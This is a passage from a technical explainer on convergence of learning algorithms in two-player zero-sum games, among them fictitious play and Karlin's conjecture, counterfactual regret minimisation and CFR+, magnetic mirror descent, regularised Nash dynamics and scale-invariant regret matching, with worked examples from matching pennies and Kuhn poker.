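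If some row or column is never a best response during the block, the players could have made the same moves in the game without that row or column, so $D$ grows by less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$.

Otherwise, every row and every column is a best response at some moment in the block. One round changes a total by at most $a$, the largest payoff in absolute value, so by the end of the block no row is more than $2at^*$ behind the best row. The same holds for columns. The smallest row total never exceeds the largest column total, because $t\,x_t^{\top}Ay_t$ lies between them. These facts give $D\le 4at^*$ at the end of the block, however many rounds came before it.

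So take the most recent block in which every action was a best response at some point. $D$ was at most $4at^*$ when it ended, and each block since then has added less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$. After $t$ rounds in all,

$$D_t<4at^*+\tfrac12\varepsilon t,$$

which is at most $\varepsilon t$ once $t\ge 8at^*/\varepsilon$. The same bound holds if there has been no such block.

### Frequencies that wander among equilibria

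If a game has only one equilibrium, Robinson's theorem implies that the frequencies converge to it. If it has many, the frequencies approach the set of equilibria but may keep moving around within it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that in some games they can't do anything else. One example has two actions for player 1 and three for player 2:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
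|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Player 2 can limit player 1's payoff to 1/4 by always playing right, and this is player 2's only equilibrium strategy. Player 1 guarantees at least 1/4 by playing top with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4.

Suppose player 1 has played top more than three-quarters of the time. Player 2's best response is middle, which gives player 1 a payoff only for playing bottom. Bottom's total rises until it overtakes top's, and player 1 switches to bottom. Once top's share falls below 3/4, player 2 goes back to right. Right gives player 1 the same payoff for either row, so player 1 keeps playing bottom until top's share drops below 1/4. Then player 2 plays left, and the process runs the other way. Each crossing from 3/4 to 1/4 triples the number of rounds played so far, so the swings become less frequent without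 shrinking.

By Moon's theorem, player 1's frequencies never converge to a single point in a class of such games, whatever the tie-breaking rule. The theorem holds if the game and the starting frequencies meet the following conditions. Neither player can have a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy beats whatever the opponent does. Player 1's equilibrium strategies must fill a region with the same dimension as the set of all mixed strategies, as the interval from 1/4 to 3/4 does here, and each must give every action positive probability. Player 1's starting frequencies must also lie outside this region. This condition covers the usual case of starting with no record.

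Inside the region, as in the example, player 2's equilibrium action gives the same payoff against everything, so player 1 keeps playing the same action until the frequencies leave. The edge of the region needs a separate argument. If the frequencies converged to a point there, player 1 would have to keep returning to every action. But whenever player 2 departs from the equilibrium action, player 1's totals drift apart, and an action that has fallen behind can catch up only through more such departures. Moon shows that the number of departures would have to grow faster than the number of rounds, which is impossible.

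Although almost all payoff matrices have a unique equilibrium, games like this are easy to build from whole numbers or simple fractions. The wandering does not weaken the guarantee, because every strategy in the region secures the value. But a player who waits for the frequencies to settle before stopping would never stop in these games, even though the duality gap would show that the frequencies were already close to equilibrium.

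Even when the frequencies converge to a mixed strategy, the actions keep changing. Berger notes that if the actions stop changing, they must have reached a pure equilibrium, which matching pennies does not have. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) calls convergence of the frequencies alone a weak form of learning and modifies the procedure so that the strategy used in each round also converges.

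### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's induction also gives a speed. Each deleted row or column multiplies the number of rounds needed by a factor proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and it takes $m+n-2$ deletions to shrink an $m$-by-$n$ matrix to a single cell. The number of rounds is therefore at most of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{m+n-2}$. Turned round, the duality gap after $t$ rounds is at most of order

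$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)},$$

a bound that Harold Shapiro published in 1958. For two-by-two games it is $t^{-1/2}$, but for ten-by-ten games it is only $t^{-1/18}$.

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game, whatever its size. Later research gave the conjecture some support. Washburn (2001), in *A New Kind of Fictitious Play*, describes square-root convergence as typical of computational experience, and mentions an attempted proof with a technical gap that nobody had repaired. A continuous-time version converges faster, at a rate of $1/t$. Methods designed to keep regret low, where regret is how much more the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight, also typically achieve $t^{-1/2}$.

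The conjecture stood for 55 years until Daskalakis and Pan (2014) refuted it in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. In their game, both players name a number from 1 to $n$, and player 1 wins a point if the numbers match. Fictitious play can converge as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$ in this game if an adversary breaks the ties.

For $n=2$, resolving each tie in whichever way makes the gap largest gives a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. For $n=3$, this slow run is nested inside a longer one. Player 1 repeats the number 3 while player 2 plays only 1 and 2, until player 2 has played all three numbers equally often. All of player 1's actions are now tied, so both players can spend a long stretch on 1 and 2 alone, following the slow two-number run. When player 1 has also played all three numbers equally often, the pattern can begin again. Every stretch adds to $D$, and the rate slows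 to $t^{-1/3}$. Repeating the nesting gives the result for every $n$.

This left open whether the slow convergence came from fictitious play itself or from the perverse tie-breaking. Daskalakis and Pan ran preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking on these games and on games with random payoffs, and convergence appeared to match Karlin's rate. In 2021, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved the rate for every game with positive payoffs on the diagonal of the matrix and zeros elsewhere, including the number-matching game, if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. In 2025, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras, Sim and Wibisono proved it for generalized versions of rock-paper-scissors in which both players start the same way and break ties by the same rule. It seemed reasonable to hope that the conjecture would hold under a sensible tie-breaking rule.

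### Slow games without ties

Wang (2025) ruled that out in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* with a ten-by-ten game in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. No ties occur after the first move, so no tie-breaking rule can improve the rate.

The construction starts from ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The game is symmetric, so if both players open with the same action and break ties the same way, they choose the same action in every round. The duality gap is then twice the largest running total divided by $t$. Starting from rock, the players show rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, so $k$ streaks take $k^2$ rounds. The largest total rises by roughly the same amount in each streak, however long the streak is, so it grows in proportion to $k$. The gap is therefore of order $k/k^2=1/k$, or $t^{-1/2}$.

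Convergence is slower only if the largest total keeps rising faster than this. The total rises fastest per round when the streaks are short, so the way to do this is to repeatedly return the players to shorter streaks without letting the totals fall.

Wang does this with three copies of rock-paper-scissors, joined by payoffs between the copies. While the players are in one copy, their actions gradually raise the totals in the next, until they switch to it. The new copy begins with shorter streaks than the old one had reached. The $k$th visit lasts on the order of $k^2$ rounds and raises the largest total by order $k$. After $k$ visits, the largest total is of order $k^2$ and the number of rounds $t$ is of order $k^3$, so the gap is of order $1/k$, or $t^{-1/3}$. Both players use the tenth action only in the first round, to set the starting totals. Wang found suitable payoffs by a brute-force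 search.

Abernethy and colleagues turn this into a procedure that can be repeated indefinitely. For every whole number $k\ge2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. As in Wang's game, both players must start with a particular move, and every best response after that is unique.

Each step takes a game with rate $t^{-1/k}$, keeps it as a block, and adds new actions around it. Within the block, the players follow a long segment of their path from the original game. One of the new actions marks the end of this segment. Its payoffs match those of a leading action in the block, with a correction for how much of the segment remains, so its total payoff stays just below the largest until the segment ends and then slightly exceeds it. The players then play this action once, which leads them to play the reset actions.

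There are two groups of $k+1$ reset actions. The first group lowers the totals of all the old actions, which keeps them out of play. The second raises those totals again until the differences between them match those near the start of a segment. Only these differences affect which action is best within the block, so the players then repeat much of their old path even though all the totals are higher than before.

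In the step from $k=2$ to $k=3$, the block is rock-paper-scissors, and each phase consists of one streak of each action. The $q$th segment runs through phases $q$ to $2q-1$, which takes on the order of $q^2$ rounds and raises the largest total by order $q$. The next segment has to begin at phase $q+1$, not $2q$, so the reset must undo almost the whole advance, which also takes on the order of $q^2$ rounds. After $q$ segments, the largest total is of order $q^2$ and the number of rounds is of order $q^3$, as in Wang's game. Each further step raises both exponents by one, which gives $t^{-1/4}$, $t^{-1/5}$ and so on.

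So no single power of $t$ bounds the gap in every zero-sum game, even without ties. Abernethy and colleagues developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and formalized the proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. They leave open how slow the worst case can be for a given number of actions. When each player has $n$ actions, the exponent in their games is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, while Shapiro's bound allows one as small as $1/(2n-2)$.

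### How many rounds a small gap takes

Ignoring constants, a gap that shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$ reaches 0.01 after $100^k$ rounds.

| Game | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Any game, if Karlin had been right | $t^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| Wang's game, 10 actions each | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1 million |
| Abernethy and colleagues' game for $k=4$, 20 actions each | $t^{-1/4}$ | 100 million |
| Number matching with 10 numbers and the worst tie-breaking | $t^{-1/10}$ | $10^{20}$ |
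| Shapiro's upper bound for any game with 10 actions each | $t^{-1/18}$ | $10^{36}$ |

The constants can matter a lot. In matching pennies, with ties going to heads, the gap takes about 20,000 rounds to reach 0.01, which is close to the table's 10,000. For the $k=4$ game the table's figure is almost meaningless, because the players need about $10^{67}$ rounds to complete the first segment and reset. For $k=5$ they need about $10^{351}$. The payoffs in these games are also peculiar. In the 11-action game for $k=3$, the largest payoff is more than $10^{29}$ times the smallest nonzero one. The construction settles what convergence rate can be guaranteed for all games, but it gives little reason to expect such slow convergence in games people want to solve for other reasons.

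Changing the step size can speed up fictitious play. In the ordinary version, the frequencies move a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards the latest best responses. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the fraction that makes the duality gap smallest. If both players start at rock, the best response is paper, and the best fraction is 2/3. Paper and scissors are then equally good replies, but a player who picks paper again can't reduce the gap, so the method would get stuck. Markakis and Santorinaios avoid this by requiring a small minimum step.

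They prove that the gap then shrinks as $1/t$, so a gap of 0.01 would take 100 rounds if the constant were 1. But the constant depends on the game, and they could not bound it. In their experiments on random games with $n$ actions each, the gap was roughly $n/t$. Each round takes more computation because the players have to search for the best step, but the variant was still much faster on a random 50-by-50 game, reaching a gap of 0.0001 in just over 4 seconds, compared with about 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play. Ordinary fictitious play appears to follow Karlin's rate on random games, though nobody has proved that it must.

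## Counterfactual regret minimisation, and average versus final strategies

Fictitious play approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, but in some games it needs impractically many rounds. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method behind most strong poker programs, has a better guarantee that its duality gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ in every such game. It also works directly on the game tree, so the payoff matrix doesn't have to be written out. The guarantee applies to the average of the strategies played during training. The final strategy can be highly exploitable, and much recent research is on methods whose final strategy also converges.

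### Regret and the duality gap

A player's regret after $T$ rounds is how much more the best single strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play. If the players use $x_t$ and $y_t$ in round $t$, their regrets are

$$\text{Reg}_1=\max_x\sum_{t=1}^{T}x^{\top}Ay_t-\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t^{\top}Ay_t\qquad\quad \text{Reg}_2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t^{\top}Ay_t-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t^{\top}Ay.$$

When we add these, player 1's actual earnings appear once with each sign and cancel. What remains depends only on the average strategies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$:

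$$\text{Reg}_1+\text{Reg}_2=T\Big(\max_x x^{\top}A\bar y-\min_y \bar x^{\top}Ay\Big)=T\cdot\text{gap}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

The duality gap of the average strategies therefore equals the total regret divided by the number of rounds. The cancellation works only in a zero-sum game, where one player's gains are the other's losses. The quantity $D_t$ in Robinson's proof is the total regret of two players using fictitious play.

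Because of this identity, each player can minimise regret independently. If both follow rules that keep their average regret small against any opponent, their average strategies must approach equilibrium. Fictitious play doesn't guarantee small regret against every opponent. In matching pennies, an opponent who predicts its actions wins all $T$ rounds. Either always showing heads or always showing tails would have at least broken even, so its total regret is at least $T$.

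### Regret matching

Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, keeps regret small against every opponent. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the player actually earned. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If no total is positive, the player can choose in any way, usually uniformly at random.

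In a game of rock-paper-scissors, the player mixes evenly in round 1 and the opponent shows rock. The player's expected score is 0, while rock would have scored 0, paper 1 and scissors −1, so the regret totals start at 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. Only paper's total is positive, so the player shows paper in round 2. The opponent shows scissors, and the player loses 1. Rock would have scored 2 more than paper did, and scissors 1 more, so the totals become 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors. In round 3, the player shows rock with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3.

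The proof that this works is short. Let $R$ be the list of totals with negative entries replaced by zero, and let $g$ be the list of regrets from the next round. Averaged over the player's own probabilities, $g$ is always zero, because nobody can do better on average than they did. Those probabilities are proportional to $R$, so $R$ and $g$ are perpendicular. In the example, $R=(0,1,0)$ before round 2 and $g=(2,0,1)$. Adding a perpendicular vector increases the squared length of $R$ by at most the squared length of $g$, which with $n$ actions and a payoff range of $\Delta$ is at most $n\Delta^2$. After $T$ rounds no total can exceed $\Delta\sqrt{nT}$, and the average regret is at most

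$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt T}.$$

With 10 actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, two such players reach a gap of 0.01 within 400,000 rounds. Shapiro's general bound for fictitious play guarantees the same gap only after about $10^{36}$ rounds.

### Counterfactual regret

Regret matching needs a regret total for every pure strategy, which is impractical in games with many turns. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed how to keep totals only for the actions at each information set and run regret matching separately at each one. The hard part is valuing an action deep in the game tree, since the player may rarely get there.

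Their answer is the counterfactual value. For player 1, an information set $I$ and an action $a$, it is

$$v_t(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{t}(h)\,u_t(h,a).$$

Here $u_t(h,a)$ is player 1's expected payoff from taking $a$ at position $h$ if both players then follow their current strategies. The weight $\pi_t(h)$ is the product of the probabilities of the chance events and the opponent's actions on the way to $h$, excluding player 1's own. It equals the probability of reaching $h$ if player 1 always chose the actions that lead there. The regret for $a$ in round $t$ is $v_t(I,a)$ minus the average of these values over all actions at $I$, weighted by player 1's current probabilities.

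Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. Player 1 checks or bets one more chip. After a check, player 2 also checks or bets. A player facing a bet folds or calls, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. In one information set, player 1 holds the queen, has checked, and faces a bet. Player 2 has either the jack or the king, and each of these deals has a probability of 1/6.

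In round 1, both players choose each action with equal probability. Player 2 bets half the time with either card, so each position has a weight of $1/6\times1/2=1/12$. Folding loses one chip at both positions, for a counterfactual value of −1/6. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for a value of 0. Player 1's even mix is worth −1/12, so the regrets are −1/12 for folding and 1/12 for calling. From round 2, player 1 always calls here.

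Both players have also updated their strategies at every other information set. In round 2, player 2 always bets after a check when holding the jack or the king, which raises each weight to 1/6. Folding is now worth −1/3 and calling 0. Player 1 already calls, so the regrets are −1/3 and 0, and the totals are −5/12 for folding and 1/12 for calling. Player 1 now always bets with the queen at the start, so they never reach this information set in round 2. The totals still change because the weights don't depend on player 1's own choices.

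If the weights included player 1's own action probabilities, player 1 would learn nothing at information sets it currently avoids. It might avoid a good first move only because it plays the next decision badly, and it would never discover this.

The weighting also makes the local regrets add up correctly. Compare player 1's strategies over $T$ rounds with some fixed alternative $x^*$. The difference in total payoff is

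$$\sum_I \rho^*(I)\sum_a x^*(a\mid I)\,R_T(I,a),$$

where $R_T(I,a)$ is the total regret for $a$ at $I$, and $\rho^*(I)$ is the probability that player 1's own choices under $x^*$ lead to $I$. Since $x^*$ stays the same in every round, $\rho^*(I)$ can sit outside the running total. The opponent's strategy changes from round to round, so its contribution has to go into each round's regret before player 1 adds it up. With perfect recall, player 1 makes the same earlier choices on the way to every position in $I$, so a single $\rho^*(I)$ is enough. All these probabilities are at most 1. The overall regret therefore can't exceed the sum, over information sets, of the largest positive total at each.

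Zinkevich and colleagues combine this with the bound for regret matching. If player 1 has $N$ information sets with at most $n$ actions at each, player 1's average regret is at most

$$\frac{\Delta N\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt T}.$$

Counterfactual regret minimisation outputs the average strategy, which weights each round's strategy at an information set by the player's own probability of reaching that set. After two rounds of the algorithm on Kuhn poker, player 1's average strategy at the queen's information set is still an even mix of folding and calling, because player 1 could not reach that set under the strategy from round 2.

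The first large test was two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bets have a fixed size. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands together, which cut the game to about $1.65\times10^{12}$ positions and 57 million information sets. They also sampled the cards in each round instead of considering every deal. After 2 billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the best possible opponent within the simplified game could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds.

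The general bound doesn't explain this success, because with tens of millions of information sets it still allows an average regret hundreds of times the range of payoffs after 2 billion rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues prove a tighter bound for poker that doesn't depend on how finely they group the cards. Even so, people use CFR mainly because it works much better in practice than its worst-case bounds guarantee.

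### CFR+ and alternating updates

Tammelin published CFR+, a faster version of CFR, in 2014, and researchers soon used it to solve two-player limit hold'em. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, list its three changes: a new version of regret matching called RM+, alternating updates, and a weighted average. The average typically gives round $t$ a weight of $t$, so poor early strategies count for less. The proved worst-case convergence rate is still $t^{-1/2}$.

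RM+ resets every negative total to zero after each round. In the earlier Kuhn poker example with the queen, if player 2 stops bluffing from round 3 and bets only with the king, folding becomes better than calling by 1/6 per round. Under ordinary regret matching, folding starts from −5/12, so player 1 keeps calling for three more rounds before folding's total turns positive. Under RM+, folding starts from 0. After one round the totals are 1/6 for folding and 1/12 for calling, so player 1 folds two times in three.

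With alternating updates, player 1 updates first and player 2 responds to the new strategy rather than the old one. This changes the identity between regret and the gap. Player 1's regret compares strategies against $y_t$ while playing $x_t$, but player 2's regret now treats player 1 as playing $x_{t+1}$. The earnings no longer cancel completely:

$$T\cdot\text{gap}=\text{Reg}_1+\text{Reg}_2-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_{t+1}-x_t)^{\top}Ay_t.$$

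The gap uses the average of $x_2,\dots,x_{T+1}$ for player 1. The last sum measures how much player 1's updates improve on the old strategies against an unchanged opponent. With RM+ it is never negative, because each update adds weight to actions that did better than average and removes it from those that did worse. Alternation therefore cannot hurt through this term, although it also changes the regrets themselves.

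Alternation makes CFR+ 10 to 100 times faster in practice, according to Li and Huang's *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026). A common explanation is that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect prediction of the next round. Li and Huang tested this on a family of two-by-two games by giving player 2 the same new information in two ways. One method added it permanently to the regret totals, as alternation does, and the other used it for a single choice and then discarded it. The second method's gaps were 5 to 154 times as large, with a median of about 29.

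That is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but it doesn't provide another. Li and Huang prove that the two methods' strategies keep differing by at least a fixed amount if two conditions hold. They observed both conditions throughout their tests but could not prove either. Across 47 matrix games, lower regret accounted for a median of 60% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. They also cite a contrasting result for fictitious play on matching pennies, where alternation alone leaves regret growing like $\sqrt T$ from almost every starting point, while prediction keeps it constant. The effect of alternation on CFR+ therefore seems to depend on the details of regret matching.

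### Why the final strategy can be bad

The identity involves only the average strategies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. Neither it nor low regret alone can limit how exploitable the final strategy $x_T$ is.

Suppose both players in matching pennies adjust their probabilities continuously, raising the probability of an action in proportion to how much better it does than their current mix. Biologists call this the replicator dynamics, and it is also a continuous version of a standard low-regret method. If $p$ and $q$ are the players' probabilities of heads,

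$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(4q-2)\qquad\qquad\frac{dq}{dt}=q(1-q)(2-4p).$$

The product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ never changes, because any change in $p(1-p)$ exactly offsets the change in $q(1-q)$. It is largest at the equilibrium, where $p=q=1/2$, so players who start anywhere else never reach it. If they start at $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, both probabilities swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, and each averages 1/2 over a full cycle.

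Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extend this result to games with turns and hidden information. If a game has an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability, a broad class of low-regret dynamics keeps returning close to where it started. With steps of finite size, play can instead spiral outwards under ordinary gradient learning, in which each player moves a short distance in the direction that raises their own payoff. Discrete regret matching can also fail to converge. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, cite a three-by-three game in which RM+ never settles, and an earlier finding that CFR diverges in rock-paper-scissors.

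A developer who trains by self-play and deploys the final network may therefore deploy a strategy from a bad point in the cycle. At $p=0.9$, an opponent who always shows tails wins 0.8 per round on average. Training for longer only moves the network round the cycle again. Average regret over the whole run can be low even when the final strategy is this exploitable.

A program that keeps its strategy in a table of probabilities can store the average strategy the same way. Averaging is harder with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their strategies. A developer could save many versions and draw one at random before each game, but that takes a lot of storage. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* that Deep CFR, a version of CFR for neural networks,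 trains an additional network to imitate the average, which introduces errors. The difficulty of averaging is the main practical reason to want a method whose last iterate, the strategy held at the end of training, converges.

### Magnetic mirror descent

One way to stop the cycling is to pull each player towards a fixed reference strategy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call the reference a magnet and the method magnetic mirror descent. In each round, a player with strategy $\pi_t$ and magnet $\rho$ moves to

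$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a\pi(a)\,q_t(a)-\alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

where $q_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current strategy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$, measures how far $\pi$ is from $\rho$. The player wants a high payoff but pays for moving away from the magnet, at a price $\alpha$ called the temperature, and for moving away from the current strategy, at a price set by the step size $\eta$. The maximisation has an explicit solution:

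$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

The exponent outside the brackets reduces the influence of old payoffs. Each round, it multiplies every earlier payoff's effect on the log-probabilities by $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$. If $\alpha=0$, this factor is 1, so old payoffs keep their full influence and the cycling returns.

Sokota and colleagues prove that the strategies converge if $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. The divergence from the solution shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\alpha\eta$ per round, so it falls exponentially, which mathematicians call linear convergence.

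With a uniform magnet, the solution is a quantal response equilibrium, which generally only approximates a Nash equilibrium. Each player chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{q(a)/\alpha}$, so players prefer better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. In ordinary matching pennies the two equilibria coincide, because the Nash equilibrium is also uniform. In the version where a match on heads pays 2, player 1's Nash equilibrium strategy shows heads two times in five, and the magnet pulls it towards one in two. The table shows the results at different temperatures with the largest step size that the theorem allows.

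| Temperature $\alpha$ | Player 1's final probability of heads | Player 1's exploitability | Rounds that guarantee a 100-fold fall in divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.18 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.017 | about 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.0016 | about 180,000 |

Each tenfold cut in the temperature makes the final strategy about ten times less exploitable, but the guaranteed time becomes about a hundred times longer.

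A natural remedy is to lower the temperature gradually, or to let the magnet lag behind the current strategy. Sokota and colleagues tested both on four small games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. The final strategies approached a Nash equilibrium about as fast as the average strategies of CFR, or faster, though CFR+ still did best. These results are experimental, and *NashDreamer* notes that the method is proven to converge only to the quantal response equilibrium. In games with turns, even that proof covers only a version that works with whole plans of play. The simpler version, which applies the update separately at each information set, converged in Sokota and colleagues' tests but has no convergence proof.

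They also trained neural networks on phantom tic-tac-toe and a small hidden-information version of the board game Hex. Magnetic mirror descent became less exploitable between 1 million and 10 million training steps, as estimated by training an opponent against it. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did not reliably do so with its default settings. This fits the worry about deploying a final network, although better settings might have changed PPO's result.

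### Regularised Nash dynamics

Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) also uses a reference strategy, but moves it in stages so that the pull towards it eventually disappears. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps.

They first change the payoffs. When player 1 takes action $a$ and player 2 takes action $b$, player 1 receives

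$$r(a,b)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\rho_1(a)}+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_2(b)}{\rho_2(b)},$$

and player 2 receives the negative of this. A player who uses an action more often than the reference does pays a penalty to the other player, so the game remains zero-sum. The players then learn by the replicator dynamics until they settle. Finally, the strategies they settled on become the new references, and the process starts again.

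The change in payoffs turns the closed orbits into inward spirals. Perolat and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that the divergence from the modified game's solution falls at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$. This solution is biased towards the reference, as it is with a fixed magnet, but the next stage starts from a better reference.

The 2022 paper illustrates this with matching pennies, using $\alpha=0.2$ and reference strategies in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. The paper gives the solution of the first stage, and the later rows come from solving the same equations again.

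| Stage | Player 1's probability of heads | Player 2's probability of heads | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial references | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.263 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.387 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.01 |

In a matrix game, each stage reduces the divergence from every equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new solution and the old one, so the stages can't cycle. The 2020 paper proves convergence to an exact equilibrium only for games where every equilibrium gives all actions positive probability, and conjectures that convergence holds in general. Many games don't meet this condition because they include moves that no good player would ever make.

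The theorem also assumes that the players solve each modified game exactly. DeepNash, which used R-NaD to play the board game Stratego, instead trained a neural network for a fixed number of steps per stage. Its developers deployed the final network with an added procedure that removed very low-probability actions, many of which were blunders.

Ren and colleagues find that related methods that combine modified payoffs with regret matching can converge slowly, oscillate or stall when people set the reference and temperature by hand. Their version adjusts both during training.

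### Regret matching with a final strategy that converges

Regret matching has no temperature or step size to set. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 multiplies the regret totals by 100 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers call this scale invariance, and some suspect it is why regret matching does so well in practice. Methods with better theoretical convergence rates, on the order of $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, have existed since the early 2000s, but they lacked this property and were usually slower on large games.

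Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, combine the two advantages. They treat the length of the vector of regret totals as the inverse of a step size, so when the totals are large, one more round's regrets barely change the probabilities. Predictive RM+, the fastest earlier variant, adds a guess about the next round's payoffs before choosing a strategy, but it can make the totals shrink. The player then takes larger steps again and becomes harder for the other player to predict. On one three-by-three game, this slows predictive RM+ to a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

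After adding the guess, IREG-PRM+ subtracts the same number from every total, chosen so that the length doesn't change. This ensures that the length never falls from one round to the next. To make the guess, both players use the payoffs they would get from their strategies before the guess is added, which takes an extra evaluation of the game in each round.

Zhang and colleagues prove that each player's regret then stays below a constant, however long they play. Each player's regret is at most a term that grows with the prediction errors, minus a term that grows with how far the player's own predictions move the strategy. One player's errors come from the other player's movements. If the sum of the squared movements were too large, the subtracted terms would outweigh the error terms and the players' total regret would be negative. But the total regret is $T$ times a duality gap, which is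 never negative, so the sum of the squared movements is bounded, and so is each player's regret.

By the identity, the gap of the average strategies is at most a constant divided by $T$. If the squared movements have a bounded sum, at least one of the first $T$ rounds must also have a very small movement, and the strategy in that round has a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$. This result, called best-iterate convergence, guarantees that a good strategy appeared in some round, but a developer still has to compute gaps to find it.

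For games with turns, Zhang and colleagues run the method inside CFR. The proof then requires an equilibrium in which each player's own choices reach all of that player's information sets with positive probability. No such equilibrium exists if a player can make a clear blunder and still have decisions left. The constants also depend on the game, and can be large if the equilibrium rarely reaches some information set.

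Sullins and Kash remove a different restriction by proving the same rates when each player uses the previous round's payoffs as the guess, which avoids the extra evaluation. They also cover alternating updates. This matters because the fastest version in each of Zhang and colleagues' six test games used either alternating or ordinary simultaneous updates.

In those experiments, the final strategies did much better than the theorems guaranteed. Under most of the methods tested, including IREG-PRM+, the last iterate's gap appeared to shrink by a roughly constant factor per round, and Zhang and colleagues could not explain why.

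In September 2026, Li and Huang showed that in matrix games the length of each player's vector of regret totals rises towards a finite limit, so the step size stabilises. They then proved that the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, even one with many equilibria. In some games with many equilibria, the action frequencies in fictitious play keep moving among them forever.

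The constant factor requires more. Li and Huang assume that the game has only one equilibrium. They take the payoffs of the actions in its support, subtract the value of the game from each, and find the resulting matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. If the limiting step size times the largest singular value is less than 1, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. For a direction with singular value $\sigma$ and a limiting step size $\eta$, the factor is

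$$\sqrt{1-\eta^2\sigma^2+\eta^4\sigma^4},$$

and the slowest direction sets the overall pace. In matching pennies, the only nonzero singular value is 2. A limiting step size of 0.35 would multiply the error by about 0.87 in each round.

The theorem does not guarantee that a run will end with a small enough step size. Li and Huang constructed games in which a perfectly symmetrical start leads to a limit that violates this condition. When they moved the players slightly off that path, every run ended at a limit that satisfied the condition. They also tested 216 random games. In all 184 where they could determine the limit numerically, the condition held and the predicted speed matched the measured speed almost exactly.

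Li and Huang cite a proof that any method that remembers all its past regrets, as this one does, must converge arbitrarily slowly in some games. For games with turns, the constant factor has been observed but not proved. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, the growth of the regret totals closely tracked the duality gap, so a developer could monitor training with that growth and compute the exact gap much less often.

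## Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

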